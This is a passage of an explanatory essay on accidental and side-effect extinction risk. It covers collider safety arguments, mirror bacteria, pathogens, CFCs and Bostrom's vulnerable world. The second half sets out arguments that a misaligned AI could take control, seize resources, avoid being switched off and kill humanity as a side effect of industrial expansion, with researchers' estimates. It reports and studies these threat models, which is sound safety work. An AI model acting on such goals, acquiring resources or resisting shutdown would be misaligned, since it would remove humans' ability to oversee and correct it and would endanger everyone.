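Their main evidence was that cosmic rays hit the Earth, the Moon and other bodies all the time, many with more energy than any collider can produce, and those bodies are still there. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used the same reasoning for the larger collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and found no danger.

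Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison because their debris flies off at great speed, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris that has more time to react with ordinary matter. Dar and colleagues dealt with this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and some would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so the physicists could calculate an upper limit on the danger of two in a billion for each year that RHIC operated.

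### When the safety analysis may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety analysis gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. To find the probability of disaster itself, one must also consider the chance that the argument has a hidden flaw. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

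P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the experts are right, and the second covers the case where they have made a mistake.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand too. The chance that the reasoning is flawed and catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

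The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. It might turn a 10 percent risk into 10.001 percent, a negligible change. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall any further.

Experts may make mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time.

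Errors can occur in a calculation or in the theory behind it. Engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody in his day knew about.

The model lies between these, and is the simplified picture of the situation to which scientists apply the theory. A model failed, for example, in the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics well enough, but had neglected the energy that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would release, which was much of the total. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese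 fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The Castle Bravo explosion was roughly two to four times as powerful as predicted. That error is larger than the narrowest safety margin in the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, although the two numbers measure different things and the margin was that narrow only at unattainable temperatures. Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can be badly wrong about an experiment they know to be dangerous, though it was far from a disaster that could end the world.

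The RHIC analysis also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if such disasters were common, only people on planets that happened to escape them would exist to ask the question. The argument about strangelets also involved about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument contained a mistake, far more than the reported risk of two in a billion.

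But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they found no hidden danger and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. This points to the weakest part of the method, the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If physicists have no good theory on which a collider destroys the Earth, that probability might be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the risk estimate changes in proportion.

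Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if a safety case is flawed is the hardest quantity to estimate, but they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to run the experiment. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the CERN collider, given the world population at the time of 6.5 billion. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it overconfident to assume so low a number without an argument for it.

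Some physicists were far more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that as an overall probability, but Mangano's written work with Steven Giddings addresses this problem better by giving several reasons why black holes at CERN would be harmless. Several theories predict that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge either, and charged black holes produced in nature would already have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both of those arguments failed, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

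Adding backup arguments of this kind quickly reduces the risk of error. If three independent arguments each had a 1 percent chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. The reduction is smaller if the arguments share an assumption.

Critics worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. They add that even if their own method has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

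The same formula applies to the claim that only a deliberate actor could cause extinction. If someone is 95 percent sure of that claim, and thinks accidental extinction has a 1 percent chance of happening this century if the claim is wrong, those beliefs imply a 0.05 percent chance of accidental extinction. The numbers are invented, but they show why even a strong argument against accidental extinction can't justify ignoring the risk. The formula doesn't identify which accidents deserve attention, because that depends on whether there is a plausible mechanism by which they could cause extinction.

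### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have proposed such a mechanism involving mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so one could come only from a laboratory.

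Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group had initially doubted that there was much danger.

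They changed their minds because living things recognise one another largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune systems detect bacteria when their own molecules fit those of the bacteria, and many would not fit a mirror bacterium's. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally removes them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep growing until their numbers killed the host. The viruses and many of the microscopic predators that keep bacteria in check outdoors would have similar trouble recognising them.

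An escape could be irreversible, because a mirror bacterium that established itself in soil, water and wild animals could spread and evolve, and nobody could treat every field, forest and ocean. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Laboratories do have accidents, and Cooper and Sweere (2026) write in *Microbial Primer* that for mirror bacteria "containment need not fail often to fail catastrophically". Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale and one of the 38, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that it could be devastating for the whole world if the bacteria "unintentionally got out of control".

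Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out a scenario in which mirror bacteria invaded many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They considered widespread harm plausible, but they did not predict human extinction, and they did not estimate how likely the scenario was or how many people would die.

Even so, mirror bacteria would undermine the usual argument that isolated groups would survive. An isolated village can avoid a human epidemic by keeping strangers out, but it can't keep out microbes that are already in its soil, livestock and drinking water. If crops failed too, people who escaped infection might starve. However, Adamala and colleagues allow that countermeasures could give limited or local protection, and a small protected population would be enough to prevent extinction.

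### Would mirror bacteria spread?

The main scientific dispute is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food. Most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for it, so it would have to rely heavily on nutrients that have no handedness. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled the competition with ordinary microbes in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) and concluded that mirror organisms were highly unlikely to establish themselves widely.

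In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied that many of these models used the same death rate for mirror and ordinary bacteria. When the models included predators that attacked only the ordinary bacteria, the mirror bacteria could invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues regarded this as a special case that mattered mainly in damaged ecosystems or where predators were unusually powerful. Agashe and colleagues consider such selective predation normal in surface waters, living soils and animal bodies.

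Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary bacteria in a lake divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, and that viruses and predators cause 70 percent of the deaths. A mirror bacterium that escaped both would die at a rate of only 0.3 a day, so it could spread even if poor food cut its growth to 0.4 divisions a day. If viruses and predators caused only 20 percent of the deaths, it would die at 0.8 a day and, at the same growth rate, disappear. Whether a mirror bacterium could spread therefore depends on what kills bacteria in real environments and how much the shortage of food would slow its growth. Both can be studied without making one, by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients.

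Early results give the sceptics some support. Slides from a US National Academies workshop reported that ordinary bacteria grew far less when they had to live on mirror-image nutrients, though the slides called their main example extreme. Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly at first, but expect they could evolve to use more foods.

Immunologists disagree too. Perrin, a scientist, told AAI that the 2024 warning contained too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria carry mirror-image amino acids in their outer coats and that mammals can make antibodies against them, but it cautions that this type of response would probably not be enough to rely on. Cooper and Sweere agree that some existing antibiotics should work, but note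 that antibiotics often fail in patients whose immune systems cannot help clear an infection.

The September 2025 workshop did not resolve any of this. One participant concluded that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

Policymakers have acted before the evidence is settled, which is reasonable when mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create them and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, while research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, should continue. Experts at a roundtable run by the UK's Government Office for Science (2025) made the same distinction between molecules and organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that hundreds of scientists and other specialists had backed safeguards at meetings in California and Paris,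 and that Germany's biosafety committee had supported the main findings after its own review. A UNESCO committee has called for a moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to set up international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

These warnings also affect whether an escape would count as an accident. It would have before, but now that leading biologists have explained the danger, the harm would be closer to a side effect, like the harm from asbestos after its dangers were known.

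### Escaped pathogens

Engineered viruses and ordinary bacteria are closer to existing technology than mirror bacteria, but most researchers doubt that one of them could kill everyone. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and it may not have been the only cause in those cases. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists may have killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but many people survived.

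An epidemic eventually fades because, as people die or recover, those still infectious meet fewer people they can infect. In the simplest textbook model, if each patient initially infects three others, about 6 percent of the population, or around 490 million people today, never catches the disease. If each patient initially infects five others, about 57 million people avoid infection. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody takes precautions. In reality, people try to avoid infection and some already live in isolation, so more would probably escape.

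The historical record is a weaker guide to engineered diseases, and there are some worrying exceptions among animals. A fungus that infects amphibians' skin has probably wiped out dozens of species. It was helped by being able to survive in water and on hosts it does not kill, so it did not have to die out with its victims. Mirror bacteria would share that advantage, unlike most human viruses.

In 2023, Gopal and colleagues described a "stealth" pandemic, in which most people catch a disease before anyone notices symptoms. This scenario weakens one of RAND's main arguments, because people can't isolate themselves from a danger they don't know about. But Gopal and colleagues were describing how civilisation might collapse, and communities with almost no outside contact could still escape.

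Expert estimates of the risk from engineered diseases vary widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, judged in 2017 that an engineered disease was extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, but they did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction, within a century.

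Neither estimate is specifically about accidents, which probably account for a smaller share of the extinction risk than of the risk of a terrible pandemic. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could release several diseases in many places and adapt when one failed, whereas a laboratory leak would normally start one outbreak in one place. An escaped pathogen could kill a great many people and severely weaken society, but it would probably cause extinction only in combination with another disaster.

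### The ozone layer

RAND's team thought nobody would make enough heat-trapping gas to end human life without knowing what they were doing. The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) gives some reason to doubt that people always notice when they are changing the atmosphere. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace the poisonous and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs were safe to breathe and did not burn, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam.

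In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happened to CFCs after their release. The gases drifted up to the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and freed their chlorine. The chlorine destroyed ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The reaction did not use up the chlorine, so a single atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. By 1974 factories had been producing CFCs for more than 40 years, and nobody involved had intended any harm.

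In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which existing models had not predicted. A satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out almost completely. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

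Luck played some part in this. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine, and Crutzen thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand it.

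It's less clear that this would have killed everyone. NASA scientists later calculated that without a treaty, CFCs would have destroyed about two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. That would have damaged crops and sea life and caused a great deal of cancer, but people could have covered their skin and stayed out of the sun while they worked out the cause. Producers made only about a million tonnes of CFCs a year at the peak, and at that rate it would have taken centuries to make the few hundred megatons in RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario. The ozone case shows that ordinary business can damage the whole planet by accident, but also that a gradual process gives people time to discover the damage and stop.

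### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped correct the RHIC analysis, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People don't know how to uninvent a technology, and he argues that they have avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

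He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, only some of which require anyone to intend harm.

| Type | What goes wrong | Does it need malice? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by using it | No: an accident |
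| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Yes |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain weapons that they have strong reasons to use first | Not a wish for extinction: usually lesser intent |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | No: a side effect |

The atmospheric-ignition scare, colliders, and mirror bacteria made by people unaware of the danger would all belong to Type 0. CFCs started as Type 0 and moved towards Type 2b once people knew about the damage but still had reasons to keep using them.

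The scheme is useful for showing that malice is only one route to disaster. It is less helpful on extinction, because Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade, as devastation. A technology could easily be a black ball in his sense and still leave billions of people alive. Critics can also object that the urn makes black balls seem more likely than past experience gives reason to think, since people usually learn about an invention's dangers gradually, through small trials and minor accidents. This gradual learning does protect people, but it would not help if a technology's first serious accident killed everyone.

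### If AI speeds up research

Even an AI with no goals of its own could add to these dangers by helping people make discoveries faster, because more research means more chances of a disastrous discovery. If each risky project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent for a hundred projects and nearly 10 percent for a thousand.

Faster research also leaves less time to act on a warning before someone can build the dangerous thing. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least ten years before they expected anyone to be able to make them. AI could shorten that time, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. If ten years became two, governments would have much less time to agree on rules. AI could also make expertise easier to get, which could let less careful laboratories attempt work that only a few institutions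 can do now. However, building a living cell takes physical experiments as well as ideas, so AI may not speed up biology as much as mathematics.

The same tools could make accidents less likely. AI could help researchers discover hazards, monitor the atmosphere or develop treatments, and it could check safety arguments more thoroughly than a small committee. A computer-checked proof can rule out calculation errors, but not errors in the underlying model. The Castle Bravo designers could have done every calculation correctly and still left out the lithium-7.

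## The view that an AI could end humanity as a side effect of other goals

An AI with goals of its own could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. When engineers dam a river to generate electricity, the rising water drowns the ants in the valley, though the engineers have nothing against ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI much more capable than humans to treat people the same way. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case at length, and Soares makes it more briefly in *But why would the AI kill us?*, written for people who think an indifferent AI would leave them alone. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect".

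### From indifference to extinction

The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody builds an AI far more capable than humans, and its goals leave out human survival.
2. The AI can pursue almost any goal better with more resources and less interference, so it takes control.
3. Its use of resources on a vast scale destroys things people need to live, such as farmland and a tolerable temperature.
4. People die everywhere, though their deaths were never the AI's goal.

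The worry about goals comes from how developers make AI. They adjust a system repeatedly until it performs well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and the system ends up with whatever drives happened to produce good performance. According to a review of the book in Astral Codex Ten, nobody yet really understands how to give an AI specific goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and this gave people a taste for sugar and sex. They later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy those tastes without helping them reproduce. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise make it want something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, and it would get that thing in ways other than being helpful once it could.

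Some things would be useful to an AI whatever its goal. An AI designed to prove theorems and one designed to build rockets would both benefit from more energy and more computers, and neither would be likely to succeed if people switched it off. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), notes that people consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more to survive. Yudkowsky's version of this point, that an AI could use your atoms for something else, became a slogan.

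The land, water and sunlight that keep people alive would be far more valuable to an AI than the atoms in their bodies. All human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a tenth as much as the cement the world makes in a year.

Soares focuses on energy. He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. An AI might also surround the sun with collectors, which would make Earth freeze. Soares argues that an AI would use any source that yielded more energy than collecting it used. He therefore disagrees with people who suggest that it would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere, since it could take both.

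### How industry could reach people nobody is hunting

Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote groups. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the website AISafety.info, accepts that it might not, but argues that those people would still be exposed to the side effects of everything else it did. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and people's immune systems limit a pandemic, but an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

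Heat is the simplest example. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this heat hardly affects the global temperature today. Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machines added heat equal to a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight, the planet would warm by about

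255 × ((1 + *f*)^0.25 − 1) degrees Celsius

where 255 is the temperature, in kelvins, at which Earth now radiates. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming.

| Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Growth in energy use from today | Warming before feedbacks | Time if energy use doubles every 25 years | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
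| 1% | 60-fold | 0.6°C | about 150 years | about 6 years |
| 10% | 600-fold | 6°C | about 230 years | about 9 years |
| 25% | 1,500-fold | 15°C | about 260 years | about 10.5 years |

If energy use reached around 25 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the oceans could evaporate. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and a planet with an atmosphere full of steam can radiate only a little under 300. Past that limit, the temperature would keep climbing everywhere. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would go from a barely noticeable 0.6°C of warming to this point in less than five years.

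The extra energy would have to come from a source such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from space, because sunlight collected on the ground would mostly have turned into heat anyway.

Growth would use up land in a similar way. If machines covered 1 percent of the world's land and doubled their area every year, they would cover all of it in less than seven years, and half would still be free a year before that. People in a remote desert might see little change until shortly before they lost their home. Living far away would delay their deaths, but the expansion would still kill them even if nobody went looking for them.

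All this assumes that the AI keeps expanding on Earth and that nobody can stop it. Its industry might grow much more slowly than in these examples, but that would help only if people regained control in the meantime or the AI moved its industry elsewhere. People stopped making CFCs when they learned that the gases damaged the ozone layer, but after an AI takeover they could understand the danger and still be unable to close the factories.

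### Whose accident would it be?

Extinction of this kind would be an accident for developers who had not expected their AI to take over. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, uses the word this way. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident".

But some developers expect it might happen. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post. Someone who builds a system while believing this has knowingly accepted a risk of extinction,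 which makes the harm closer to a side effect than an accident.

The AI would foresee the deaths as a side effect, because a system able to run its own industrial civilisation would predict that boiling the oceans would kill people.

One of RAND's four requirements was an objective to cause human extinction. Under the indifference argument, an AI would still have to meet the other three in some form, by controlling physical systems, overcoming human resistance and running without human maintenance, but it could cause extinction while pursuing a different goal if it had no concern for people. If such an AI is possible, RAND's finding about intent applies only to the scenarios the team studied.

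Still, this argument partly supports the view that extinction needs an actor, because somebody or something must keep building until the planet is uninhabitable. RAND thought an AI would have to take follow-up actions against survivors. In this scenario, industrial growth would kill the survivors without being aimed at them.

One of Soares's arguments is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, so the AI would have a reason to remove them. Those deaths would be a means to an end rather than a side effect. The AI might not kill everybody for this reason, since herders without computers would pose no such threat for a long time. Extinction would then require either that the AI kill everyone who could ever become a rival or that the side effects of its industry kill the survivors.

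### Might the AI's goals turn out harmless?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitation learners, which learn to do what a human demonstrator would do, would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which suppose that a subroutine in the system could take over its behaviour to pursue ends of its own.

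If they are right, developers could build very capable AI without meeting the first condition of the indifference argument. But the leading companies use reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for getting results, so it can teach behaviour that no human demonstrated. Even if training by imitation alone is safe, that offers limited reassurance about the systems these companies are building.

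Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Soares for Clearer Thinking, objected that today's chatbots mostly seem to be trying to help. This is some evidence about their goals, but the comparison with evolution suggests why the helpful behavior might not last. A person eating fruit 50,000 years ago would have looked like someone who wanted nourishment. No one could have seen that the person wanted sweetness until sweeteners became available. Similarly, an AI with few options may behave the same whether it wants to help people or wants something that usually goes with helping them.

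Christiano doesn't think developers have solved this. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Takeovers that fail or never start

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the case for doom to two claims: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways people might survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals could keep it from destroying people, or people could reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them.

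In this scheme, humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the chance of destruction is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. If each chance were 50 percent, the result would be about 6 percent. If each were 90 percent, it would be about 66 percent. People who disagree moderately about each stage can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

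Some of the stories also have to stay true for a long time. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of missing a dangerous system, they would have about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one in a century. A ban's risk of failure would also add up over time, and the ban would become harder to enforce as AI got cheaper to build.

The scheme is less detailed about what happens between a failure of oversight and the destruction of humanity. An AI might try to take over and fail, and the attempt might frighten governments into the ban they had previously refused. It might also never try. If AI improves gradually, there could be a long period in which a system with unwelcome goals would gain more by cooperating with humans and other AIs than by starting a fight it might lose. This is a good reason to doubt that every AI with the wrong goals would attempt a takeover, though it is less reassuring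 about an AI that was confident of winning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, doubts a later step in the argument. He writes that even if an AI were superintelligent and wanted to take over, one would still have to explain how this led to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who fears this outcome explain it with any sophistication, and he finds that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak. He thinks people who predict a war between AI and humans know very little about how wars work.

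Marcus's complaint is fair for scenarios that consist of a series of clever attacks. The argument about heat and land partly answers it, because that argument does not require a campaign of extermination after the takeover. But it assumes the takeover succeeds, and whether an AI could win a conflict with humans is a separate question.

### Why an AI might spare people

Christiano wrote the most detailed reply to Soares's post, in a comment below it. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50 percent than 99 percent because an AI would gain so little by killing them. Keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. He guessed that this would reduce the resources it eventually gained by spreading through space by between a billionth and a trillionth.

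Soares's own figure supports the same conclusion. If the living world holds as much energy as ten days of sunlight, an AI that spared it could gather that much energy elsewhere in about ten days, using collectors of the same area.

When sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight preference could decide whether an AI does it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, so it might well care a little about the civilisation that created it. It might also slightly prefer that people die, and that preference would be just as decisive.

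Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that did not care about humans at all. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it fully safe. He also thinks a tiny bit of caring could go wrong. An AI might care about something resembling humans and build an improved imitation of them, much as people who protect nature might redesign it to prevent wild animals from suffering.

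Christiano is right that an argument about a completely indifferent AI does not cover one that cares slightly about people. But a slight preference helps only if the AI wants actual people to go on living. A preference that usually matched this one in training might no longer match it once the AI had vastly more options.

Soares thinks a capable AI would soon have no use for humans as trading partners, because it could make better partners from the same materials. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which survive today largely because some people like them.

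Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggests that an AI might also keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might make a deal with distant parties it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. A commenter replied that the aliens would have to be so sad about the absence of humans in particular that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it. Soares finds such rescues conceivable but doesn't claim to have thought about them much. Nobody knows whether any such aliens exist, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

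People could also die in several situations even if keeping them alive took few resources. An impatient AI might be very reluctant to accept a month's delay. An AI might care slightly about people but never act on it, as human organisations often neglect small, easy tasks unrelated to their main work. Several AIs might also be competing with one another.

Christiano thought competition between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If AIs are at war, one that expands a few days faster may capture a much larger share of the resources, even though the AIs collectively gain nothing from hurrying. Each might prefer people to survive but be unwilling to lose the war for their sake, so extinction would still be a side effect. Christiano thought total indifference to people was a less likely cause than competition, killings during the takeover or an AI with unusual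 preferences.

The threat from rival AIs built by humans seems easier to manage without killing anyone. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using a tiny share of its resources. This would work for an AI that has already taken control, but a weaker one in the middle of a takeover might not have enough guards.

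People might survive in conditions very unlike today's. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight concern for people could boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. It could use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as software, which he does not count as death if they would agree to it on reflection. People in a shelter would not be extinct, but they would depend entirely on the AI.

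### One estimate of the deaths

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction within 300 years. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are most useful as an illustration of his reasoning.

He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would be too weak to protect people from industrial expansion. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is strong enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that might not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent.

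| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate | Grade of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Side effect |
| Killing in order to win or keep power | 5% | Means to another end |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 4% | Closest to deliberate pursuit |

By this estimate, about three fifths of extinction risk comes from side effects, and only about a sixth from AIs that actively aim to do something fatal to people. A test only for actors seeking extinction would therefore miss most of the risk.

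The estimate depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that AIs would care at least a little about people. A commenter who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, partly because developers skilled enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. At 12 percent, small motives would save people in only about one takeover in ten, and extinction would become the likely result.

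### How researchers rate the danger

In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells quotes his opening claim that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that ordinary people, or even a US president, could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover was roughly even if AI development continued as fast as possible. He also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep the environment habitable.

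A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

None of these is an estimate of extinction, though news reports can make them look like one. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. If the coin flip and Greenblatt's 25 percent were both right, the chance of a takeover that led to extinction would be about 12 percent. That figure combines two people's guesses, but it shows how much the risk of extinction can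 depend on whether people would survive losing control.

Other researchers have estimated the chance of extinction itself. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high".

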